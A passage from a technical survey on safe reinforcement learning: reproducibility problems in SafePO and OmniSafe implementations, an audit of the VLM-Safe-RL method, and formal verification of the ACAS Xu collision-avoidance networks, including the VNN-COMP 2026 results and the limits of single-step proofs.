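The same group maintains a second library, SafePO, which Ji and colleagues released with Safety-Gymnasium. Each of its 16 algorithms is in a single file, so a reader can follow it from beginning to end. The group followed the original papers, compared its code line by line with well-known versions where these existed, and then compared results on ten tasks. The comparison of results included cost, so it tests safety code better than the comparison with Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3.

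On three of the ten tasks, SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian and OpenAI's 2019 version fell on opposite sides of the cost limit. One was the easier constrained version of Goal with the Point robot, where the limit was 25. SafePO's version had a cost of about 38 and earned 47% of the reward of unconstrained PPO, while OpenAI's had a cost of about 19 and earned 66%. OmniSafe's own result was a cost of 25.8, just over the limit, with a standard deviation of 35. Whether PPO-Lagrangian appears to meet the limit on this task therefore depends on which library's result is used. The SafePO comparison used only a little over three seeds, so luck may account for part of the gap.

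The gap was larger for FOCOPS on a task where a car presses buttons. The original code earned 53% of PPO's reward with a cost six times the limit, while SafePO's version earned 4% with a cost 1.2 times the limit.

Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO matches or outperforms the other code, and they summarise each version by dividing its average reward by its average cost. This ratio is 0.64 for SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian and 0.41 for OpenAI's, but SafePO's version exceeded the cost limit on three tasks and OpenAI's on two. SafePO's ratio is higher partly because its cost was far below the limit on several tasks, and under a CMDP a policy gains nothing by going further below the limit. The results for each task are a better guide to whether a version respects constraints.

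### Choices that papers leave out

Such differences are common outside safe RL too. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared five popular implementations of PPO on 56 environments. Three reached superhuman performance in half their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15%. Even among the three better implementations, results differed significantly in nine environments.

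Two earlier studies had reached similar conclusions. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026) summarises a 2018 study by Henderson and colleagues as showing that unreported implementation details can reverse a published conclusion. In 2020 Engstrom and colleagues found that most of PPO's advantage over trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the older method it was meant to simplify, came from undocumented choices in the code rather than from the idea PPO is named after. Similarly, a new way of handling cost in safe RL might outperform older ones because of an unreported change in how the program scales its inputs.

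Papers also use different settings for the same baseline. *RECREG* (2026), which proposes a shielding method, uses PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline with a multiplier that starts at 10 or 100 and cannot exceed 100. Tetteh and Fleming start theirs at 0 or 0.001 with no upper bound. In their runs the multiplier moved by less than 0.046 per round at the usual step size, so it could have reached 2.3 at most after 50 rounds. The tasks and the scale of their rewards differ, so neither choice is wrong in itself. But the *RECREG* baseline penalises cost heavily from the first update, while Tetteh and Fleming's begins almost like plain PPO.

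### VLM-Safe-RL and its two signal paths

Tetteh and Fleming built their algorithm, VLM-Safe-RL, on OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian. Their work shows what a careful developer can and cannot find out with a shared library. In most driving simulators, the cost stays at zero until the car hits something, so the program gets no direct warning of an approaching collision. Tetteh and Fleming designed VLM-Safe-RL to get that warning from images.

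The method uses CLIP, a model trained to judge how well an image matches a piece of text. Tetteh and Fleming left CLIP unchanged. While the policy drives, CLIP compares images of the scene with four descriptions of good driving and four of bad driving, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". Averaging the results within each group gives a positive and a negative score, both between 0 and 1. The policy doesn't receive the images or the scores as input. The scores affect only its training, through two separate paths.

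The first path adds a bonus to the reward at every step:

new reward = task reward + 0.1 × κ × positive score.

The factor κ, called the gate, is meant to measure CLIP's confidence. It depends on the margin m, which is the image's average similarity to the good descriptions minus its average similarity to the bad ones:

κ = |2σ(100m) − 1|,

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the image matches both groups equally well, m is 0 and κ is 0, so there is no bonus. On the hard driving setting a typical margin was 0.034, which gives κ = 0.93. The gate was therefore open nearly all the time. Because of the absolute value, it also opens when an image clearly matches the bad descriptions better.

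The second path changes the multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian normally responds to the gap between average cost and the limit d. VLM-Safe-RL responds to

(average cost − d) + 0.01 × (average negative score − 0.5).

A reader can find two problems here without running the program. The negative score lies between 0 and 1, so the added term cannot exceed 0.005, while the cost gap is usually several units. The program also averages the score over a round of 20,000 steps before using it. This loses the order of events, so even a perfect collision detector could not warn of a particular collision through this term.

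### Testing each path

Tetteh and Fleming checked the second path by replaying their training logs, which covered 8,572 rounds from 189 runs. They recomputed the multiplier for each round from the recorded costs and scores, with and without the extra term. With the term, the recomputed multiplier matched the logged one to within 0.0000007. Removing the term had a negligible effect, changing the multiplier by at most 0.00036 in any run. The median cost gap was 15.2, and the term never reversed the direction in which a nonzero gap moved the multiplier.

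They also ran an ablation test, which retrains the algorithm with one component removed and everything else unchanged. The test used FormulaOne, a racing task from Safety-Gymnasium, with three seeds per version. Average cost was 40.2 with the multiplier term and 40.7 without it. This result is consistent with the replay but is much weaker evidence. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so even if every run of one version had beaten every run of the other, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.05. The replay needed no new training, but it was possible only because the program had logged its costs and scores at every round.

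A second ablation removed the gate from the reward path, and average cost rose from 30.5 to 40.2. However, the gate lowered cost for only two of the three seeds and raised it from 23.4 to 44.2 for the third. The p-value was 0.30, so this test is not enough to conclude whether the gate helps.

Tetteh and Fleming examined 360 episodes on the racing track to learn whether CLIP's scores predict collisions. For each step without a collision, they recorded whether one followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps is 1.6 seconds). They then calculated the AUC, the probability that a score is higher at a random step before a collision than at a random step with no collision ahead. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5. They tested the two scores, the margin and the gate, and all 96 results lay between 0.149 and 0.497, so none of them tended to be higher before collisions.

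A score for good driving should fall before a collision, and the positive score was lower on average in the steps before one. This was partly due to differences between whole episodes, since the results moved closer to 0.5 when each episode had its own baseline. Tetteh and Fleming had set a threshold of 0.60 in advance for the gate, and it failed in both directions, reaching only 0.58 when they reversed it. The test therefore rules out the rising alarm that the method was meant to provide, but the images may still contain some weaker information. Tetteh and Fleming did not run the test on MetaDrive, the simulator where the method's one improvement appeared.

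### Better on hard roads, worse on easy ones

The main comparison used three MetaDrive settings, each with more traffic and larger maps than the last. It also used a task from another simulator, Bullet Safety-Gym, in which a car must reach a goal. Tetteh and Fleming count an episode as catastrophic if its cost exceeds 100, four times the limit. The intervals below come from resampling the training runs.

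| Setting | Runs per algorithm | PPO-Lagrangian | VLM-Safe-RL | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) |
| MetaDrive medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) |
| MetaDrive hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 (−3.1 to +1.9) |

Catastrophic episodes became less common on the hard setting and more common on the easy one, with no detectable change on the other two. The abstract gives figures only for the hard setting, so it leaves out the harm on the easy one. Three runs per algorithm are few, but all three seeds did worse with the new method on the easy setting. Tetteh and Fleming have not found out why.

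On the hard setting, two other sets of descriptions also gave lower catastrophe rates than plain PPO-Lagrangian, at 22.2% and 20.4%, so the improvement did not depend on the exact wording. On the easy setting they gave 26.0% and 23.3%, both worse than plain PPO-Lagrangian. However, every comparison on the hard setting used the same ten PPO-Lagrangian runs, one of which had a catastrophe rate of 60%. If those ten runs were unlucky, all three sets of descriptions would look better than they are.

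It is also unclear which part of the method caused the change. The replay rules out the multiplier term, which leaves the bonus and its gate. Tetteh and Fleming ran their ablations on the racing track and did not test the two separately on MetaDrive.

### Other explanations for the improvement

The cars may have driven less. In the hard setting, the new method had many episodes with no cost and almost no reward, mostly from two of its ten training runs. The bonus may have encouraged cars to stay put, since a stationary car on a clear road can also collect it, but nobody tested that explanation. Average task return improved from −653 to −468, but this doesn't show whether the cars drove less. Return and cost had a correlation of −0.995 across all 36 MetaDrive runs, so return adds little information about progress beyond what cost already provides.

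No policy completed the first of the racing task's seven stages. Plain PPO travelled furthest and had the highest average cost, 342, while VLM-Safe-RL covered less than half that distance at a cost of 16. The training logs for this task were misleading because they included the bonus. A version without the gate logged a return of 63.8, compared with 0.7 for PPO-Lagrangian, but 63.5 of the 63.8 was bonus and only about 0.3 came from the task itself.

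The choice of baseline mattered even within OmniSafe. Tetteh and Fleming had two sets of PPO-Lagrangian runs on the racing track. One set used the same settings as VLM-Safe-RL, with 40 passes over each batch of data and a starting multiplier of 0.001. The other used 10 passes and a starting multiplier of 0. Each run was tested in the same 20 scenarios, and 2.5% of episodes were catastrophic in the first set and 18.3% in the second. VLM-Safe-RL had 8.0%, so it looks worse than the first set and much better than the second. The sets also used different seeds, and the first had only two runs, so the number of passes may not explain the whole gap.

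The published settings don't show whether the two algorithms compared on MetaDrive used the same number of passes. They list 40 passes for the runs with image scores and 10 for most other baselines based on PPO, with no separate entry for PPO-Lagrangian on MetaDrive. Tetteh and Fleming describe the reward bonus as the main difference between the two algorithms there, which implies that the settings matched. The configuration files would show whether they did.

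Chance in training may also have affected the result. Tetteh and Fleming accidentally discovered the gap of 7 to 8 percentage points between two identically configured sets of MetaDrive policies. They had trained the second set to test a different gate setting, but later found that the program had never applied it. On the hard setting, the second set had a catastrophe rate of 27.6%, only 4 points below PPO-Lagrangian. Averaging all 15 runs gives 22.1%, which reduces the improvement from 12 points to about 9.

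Fixing the seed did not remove this variation. On the racing track, two runs with the same seed and settings ended with average costs of 32.6 and 12.1 over their last ten rounds. Anyone repeating the study should therefore compare averages over many runs and not expect to reproduce any single training curve.

### Silent defects in test environments

Some problems were in the simulators and test scripts. Tetteh and Fleming meant to test on scenarios 10,000 to 10,049, outside the training pool of 10,000. But the test procedure divides the scenario number by the pool size and uses the remainder, so scenario 10,000 becomes scenario 0, and every test scenario came from the training pool. The results therefore don't show how the policies handle unfamiliar roads. MetaDrive also generates new traffic at every reset, whatever the scenario number, and a simulator reused for several episodes carries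 over information from earlier ones. For the final tests, Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for each episode. Repeated episodes then gave identical results.

These details may have affected the findings. An earlier test procedure used random traffic, a shared simulator and only 20 episodes per run. In those tests, catastrophes fell from 41.0% to 26.0% on the medium setting and barely changed on the hard one. The final procedure gave almost the opposite pattern, so a group that had stopped earlier would have reported success on a different setting. The policies and numbers of runs also changed, so the procedure may not be the only cause of the difference.

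Another fault of Bullet Safety-Gym is that using the same seed twice does not produce the same starting position, so two algorithms cannot be tested on identical episodes. Tetteh and Fleming ran 200 episodes per policy to reduce the effect of chance. On the racing track, one run had saved only its untrained starting network. They at first tested this network along with the trained ones, which raised that group's average cost from 21.6 to 117.1.

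None of these faults stops a program or produces an impossible number. Moumni and colleagues call such faults silent defects and found five of them in their own simulator for assigning electric cars to charging stations. One counter was supposed to record each car that failed to get a place, but it went up every second the car was waiting, so a test with 75 cars recorded an average of 9,402 rejections. If a safe RL program used that count as its cost, the multiplier would respond to how long cars waited instead of how many were rejected.

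Two of the other defects can spoil an ablation or a paired comparison. In one, a switch that was supposed to turn off a change to the reward left part of it on. In the other, the learning program and the simulated station breakdowns drew on the same stream of random numbers, so algorithms that used more random numbers faced different breakdowns, even with the same seed. Moumni and colleagues compared 42 pairs of runs that should have had identical breakdowns, and the breakdowns differed in all 42. They later ran 56 new experiments with and without the fix and detected no change in the conclusion of their earlier ablation, though with seven seeds they could have missed a small change.

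Their checklist has eight items, most of which a program can test automatically. For example, two algorithms run with the same seed must face the same external events, each event must raise its counter exactly once, and switching a feature off must restore the old behaviour exactly. Each check takes less than a day. When they applied the checklist to a revised version of the simulator, they found two new defects but missed three others, including a results file without column headings. Because the checklist came from a single project, it is a starting point and cannot guarantee that every defect will be found.

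### What an outsider needs to repeat the audit

Transparency requires more than publishing an algorithm's formula. Moumni and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of 400 AI conference papers, none of which documented every variable needed to repeat its results. To repeat an audit like Tetteh and Fleming's, an outsider would need:

- the exact code for the new algorithm and every baseline, with library versions;
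- all settings for each group of runs, including ones that seem unrelated to safety, such as the number of passes over the data;
- the training and test seeds, and an account of how the simulator uses them;
- task reward, bonus and cost recorded separately for each episode, with a measure of progress such as distance travelled;
- the multiplier and the signals that change it, logged at every round;
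- the trained policies, with a record of which saved network each test used;
- every run, including repeats, interrupted runs and earlier test procedures.

Some of this is easy to supply. For example, *SB-TRPO* (2025), whose algorithm extends SafePO, provides commands that specify the task, seed and cost limit, so a reader can start the matching PPO-Lagrangian run with one line.

Tetteh and Fleming disclose far more than most. They list their seeds, failed runs and abandoned test procedure, and they promise to release configurations, logs and test data once a conference or journal accepts the paper. They do not mention releasing the modified code or the trained policies. Based on the reported training times, an outsider with the code could retrain all 20 policies behind the hard-setting comparison in about 105 hours on one graphics processor. Access to the trained policies would let the outsider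 test the same cars on new roads without retraining. The overlap between training and test roads can no longer be measured, because nobody recorded which MetaDrive scenarios came up during training.

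## ACAS Xu: proving that a policy network never picks a forbidden action

Benchmarks and code libraries test a policy by running it, so they cover only the situations that come up in those runs. But because a policy network is a mathematical function, a program called a verifier can sometimes prove a statement about its output for every input in a given range.

Much of the research on proving that a policy network never picks a forbidden action uses the same 45 small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. The networks compute when the aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft.

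### A lookup table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu's designers calculated its policy by dynamic programming, not with an RL algorithm. They could do this because they had a model of how an encounter between two aircraft unfolds. Dynamic programming works backwards from outcomes to score every action in every situation, and the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores varied smoothly reduced it to just over 2 gigabytes, which was still too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

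Proofs about ACAS Xu therefore test verifiers, not safe RL algorithms. They are still relevant because a verifier needs only the trained network, so the same verifiers can check a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian.

The networks do not copy the table perfectly. Julian and colleagues put a heavier penalty on errors that could change which action scored best. With this penalty, a network kept 90–94% of the table's turn commands, compared with 72–74% without it. They also tried decision trees, which are easier to verify, but trees of up to 100 megabytes disagreed with the table in over 6% of situations. In millions of simulated encounters, the neural network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency.

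Each of the 45 networks receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The network returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means carry on, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers.

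### What Reluplex proved and refuted

A property of a network consists of a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. One property of ACAS Xu, known as φ3, concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its input region is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- angle to the intruder within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4 degrees of head-on;
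- own speed of at least 980 feet per second, and intruder speed of at least 960.

An output is forbidden if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The property holds if no input in the region produces a forbidden output. Sampling can't prove that the property holds, because the region contains infinitely many inputs.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked φ3 and nine other properties with their own verifier, also called Reluplex. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The times below are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

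| Property | Requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 109.6 |
| φ2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23.0 |
| φ3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 |
| φ4 | Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
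| φ5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 | 5.4 |
| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50.1 |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 | – |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for 1 | 11.1 |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 | 27.7 |
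| φ10 | Distant intruder after a strong left: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 |

The two refuted properties led to different conclusions. For φ8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For φ2, the developers decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if an aircraft is already turning, "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The fault was therefore in the specification, which is a validation problem. The proof attempt was still useful because the developers had to decide what the right behaviour was.

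### Exact search for a counterexample

The hidden units of these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

If we knew which ReLUs were active (had a positive input) and which were inactive, the network would reduce to linear equations. Linear programming, a standard technique, could then find an input that leads to a forbidden output or prove that none exists. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive.

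A toy network with two ReLUs shows the idea. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The property to prove is that the output is at most 1.5. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU gives zero and the output is x₁ − x₂. If x₂ is larger, the first ReLU gives zero and the output is x₂ − x₁. Both differences are at most 1, so there is no counterexample and the property holds.

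Reluplex avoids working through most combinations. It starts with trial values for all the variables and allows some ReLUs to have the wrong output for their input. It then repairs these errors one at a time, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. It also narrows the range of each variable, which often shows that a ReLU must be active or inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs determined whether the rest were active or inactive. For φ3, the deepest chain of splits averaged 22 per network, far below the 300 ReLUs in each network.

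General-purpose solvers lack this shortcut. In a test on eight simple properties with a four-hour limit, the solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none and the optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. Its successor, Marabou, uses the same general approach.

No such method is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Their proof translates a classic logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can test a clause:

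1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

This equals 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if all are false. The results for n clauses add up to n only if every clause is satisfied. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a way to do that. The result concerns the worst case, so a verifier could still be fast on the networks people use.

### Bound propagation and splitting

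The other main approach calculates bounds on the network's output without searching for particular inputs. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, passes a lower and an upper bound through the network one layer at a time.

In the toy network, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, as does the second's. Adding the two gives an output between 0 and 2. Since 2 is above 1.5, this bound doesn't prove the property. It doesn't refute it either, because the true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent, so it allows both to output 1 at once, which can't happen.

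The calculated set of outputs is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every output the network can produce and usually some that it can't. If the set doesn't overlap the forbidden region, the property is proved. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of outputs the network can't produce.

The usual remedy is to split the input region and try again on each part. Splitting x₁ at 0.5 gives:

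- x₁ from 0 to 0.5: x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.5 and x₂ − x₁ is at most 1, so the output is at most 1.5.
- x₁ from 0.5 to 1: x₁ − x₂ is at most 1 and x₂ − x₁ is at most 0.5, so the output is again at most 1.5.

The two halves cover every input, so the property is proved. Splitting x₂ at 0.5 as well would lower the bound to 1. But the number of pieces can double with each further split, and a network with many inputs may need many splits.

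Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both ReLUs in the toy network with this line gives

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel out, and the bound equals the true maximum without any splitting. This works because the lines, unlike intervals, describe how each unit depends on the inputs.

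α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, is built on such linear bounds. A ReLU also needs a line below it, and many different slopes are valid. The program adjusts these slopes, the α in its name, to make the final bound as tight as possible. If the result is still inconclusive, it splits ReLUs into active and inactive cases. The β values are multipliers that bring the extra information from each split into the bounds. A graphics processor can handle many of the resulting cases at once. The division between exact search and bounding is therefore not sharp, since Reluplex also tightens bounds and α,β-CROWN also splits ReLUs.

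### VNN-LIB and the 2026 competition

Verifiers can be compared only if they receive the same problems. VNN-LIB is a shared file format for properties, and it is used with ONNX, a common file format for networks. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the property. For φ3, it would give the limits on the five inputs and state that the "clear of conflict" score is no higher than the other four. The verifier returns "sat" if it finds a counterexample and "unsat" if it proves that none exists.

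The first version of the format had no precise grammar, so different tools accepted slightly different files. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that has one. This version can also express properties involving several networks or several runs of one network. For example, a developer could use it to require that a retrained network's scores always stay close to the old one's.

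VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. The 2026 main track had 13 tools and 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 79%.

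These three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and refuting 47. The set includes φ7, on which Reluplex had timed out, and φ8, which had taken it 11 hours. Much of the hardware is also faster, so better methods explain only part of the improvement.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much splitting contributes. It looks for a counterexample by adjusting the input step by step towards a violation, then tries linear bounds without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

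### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but there is no equally simple way to check a claimed proof. The VNN-COMP organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers test the counterexample. A false proof earns full points if no tool finds a valid counterexample.

One set of 200 problems uses two small vision transformers, networks that process images with the same attention mechanism as language models. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No other tool refuted any of ACT's answers, but the set's designers had removed most images for which a counterexample was easy to find, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also received penalties for 10 answers on other sets, including three on ACAS Xu. Its score therefore doesn't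 show whether the result is a real advance or a bug.

SobolBox, another entry, mainly samples inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of search falsification, which can find violations but can't rule them out. SobolBox's developer acknowledges that its "unsat" answers, which report that a property holds, are not proofs. Yet the tool gave that answer for 115 of the ACAS Xu properties without an error, and it earned full marks on two other sets. Good competition scores therefore don't by themselves show that a tool produces proofs.

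Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955 penalised answers, and its developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. Two sets of problems test directly for errors. The first contains logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks, and the second contains counterexamples planted where standard attacks rarely find them. α,β-CROWN's only penalised answer in the main track was on the second set. Anyone relying on a proof for a real system would be wise to repeat it with a second, independently written verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

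Rounding causes a subtler problem. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Many verifiers analyze an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while the aircraft runs a version with rounding. If a forbidden advisory and an allowed one have almost equal scores, the network on the aircraft might choose the forbidden one even though the proof about the ideal network is correct.

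The verifier also rounds numbers in its calculations. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and recalculated when it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

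Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 a counterexample's inputs had to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output missed the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its answer didn't count against tools that had reported a proof.

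A practical precaution is to prove a slightly stronger property. For φ3, this could be that some other advisory always scores better than "clear of conflict" by more than any plausible rounding error.

### Policies trained by RL and maps of unsafe inputs

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares verifiers on ACAS Xu and on networks trained for three RL tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and bringing an aircraft back into formation. Many tools took similar times on property φ1 of ACAS Xu. On the RL policies, bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of problems grew, and α,β-CROWN was among the tools that scaled best. Good performance on ACAS Xu is therefore only limited evidence that a tool will perform well on other policies.

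They also classify tools by their guarantees. A sound verifier never reports a false proof, and a complete one always reaches an answer given enough time. They list Marabou as both sound and complete. α,β-CROWN is complete only when it can keep splitting until every case is settled. They recommend exact solvers for finding concrete failures to debug, and bounding methods for proving that a policy is safe throughout a region, for example when sensor readings are uncertain.

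The formal definition of the bounding approach counts a violation only when the entire calculated output set lies in the forbidden region. Treating every other result as safe would pass a policy that chose the forbidden action for half of its inputs.

A developer who learns that a property fails will usually want to know which inputs cause the failure. Some tools therefore try to find every input that leads to a forbidden output. This is harder than finding one counterexample, and solving the problem exactly is #P-hard.

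Marzari and colleagues report results for VCAS, a related task in which the aircraft avoids collisions by climbing or descending. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region. An approximate method called RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds, covered 90.5% of the region and had an error of 0.06%. Another approximate method, PREMAP, took 12.8 seconds, covered 90.8% and had no error. For a single small network, there is little reason to accept RF-ProVe's errors to save 12 seconds. The time matters more on harder tasks, such as the aircraft rejoining a formation, where RF-ProVe covered 90% in 66 seconds and PREMAP covered 79% in 656 seconds.

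A map with 90% coverage is useful for deciding where to collect more training data. Using it as a complete list of situations to block would be risky, because a tenth of the unsafe region is missing. Coverage measures the size of a region, not how often the policy encounters it, so the missing tenth could include the situations an aircraft meets most often.

### Network size, memory and attention

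The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property holds if slightly changing certain pixels, from a single pixel up to the whole image, doesn't change the classification.

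The size of the input region can matter more. Katz and colleagues took one input point for an ACAS Xu network and tried to prove that the advisory stayed the same when each of its values changed by up to a given amount. The proof took 6 seconds for a maximum change of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, for 0.1. A larger region leaves more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive.

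Even small transformers are hard to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved. Attention multiplies input-dependent quantities together and applies an exponential function, so fixing which units are active doesn't reduce the network to linear equations. A transformer policy may also receive a history of varying length, which is hard to describe as a fixed input region.

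A recurrent policy carries a memory from one step to the next, so its action depends on that memory as well as on the current observation. To prove a property, a verifier has to cover every memory that a real sequence of events could produce, and nobody has a practical way to describe that set exactly. If the verifier also includes memories that could never arise, it may report a failure that could never occur. Most current tools check a fixed number of steps with small changes to the inputs, which leaves out much of the uncertainty about the contents of the memory.

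### A safe decision is not a safe flight

Even a correct proof of φ3 does not show that the aircraft avoids a collision. At the speeds φ3 specifies, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. They start at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude. If the aircraft are already at the same altitude, they will come that close whatever the network advises, so avoiding the collision depends on what it advised many seconds earlier.

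The same limitation applies to the robot in the Goal task. A verifier might prove that the policy never drives forwards when its lidar shows a hazard directly ahead. This would not bound the average cost per episode, because the robot could already be moving too fast to stop, or could slide into a hazard sideways. PPO also normally chooses actions at random around the network's output, so the proof would cover the policy only if the policy always used that output directly.

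Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks in closed loop, where each advisory changes the aircraft's path and so the next input. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, constant speeds, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from all possible near-collisions, one second at a time, to see whether any could have begun with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

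Bak and Tran found paths to a collision in the rounded system, then made the rounding finer until they found cases in which the original networks also allowed a collision. Julian and colleagues' simulated encounters had suggested that compressing the table improved safety overall, but an average over simulations can hide rare failures. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed.

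Verification over many steps needs an accurate model of how the aircraft move, and the number of cases to check grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for it, and only three of the approaches in their comparison table consider more than one decision at a time. When the motion is partly random, one alternative is to use a certificate to prove a bound on the risk over a whole run without tracing every path.

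## Supermartingale certificates: bounding the risk over a whole run

Proofs about single decisions, like those for ACAS Xu, can't rule out an accident later in the run, partly because small errors add up. Suppose a verifier proves that a robot's steering is never wrong by more than one degree. Over 10 metres, that error can move the robot 17 centimetres to the side, which may be enough to put it in a hazard. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that is robust at every step can still fail this way over a long run.

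A proof about whole runs has to cover the environment as well as the policy. One approach is to compute every state a run could reach, and another is to search for a certificate.

### Following all runs at once

The first approach, closed-loop reachability, starts with a set of possible starting states. Bound propagation gives a set containing every action the policy might choose in those states, and the equations of motion then give a set containing every possible next state. The program repeats this until the end of a fixed time window. If none of the state sets overlaps the unsafe region, every run from the starting set is safe throughout that window.

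Each set is an over-approximation, and its excess carries over into the next. If every step made the set 5% too wide, it would be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the excess but multiplies the computation.

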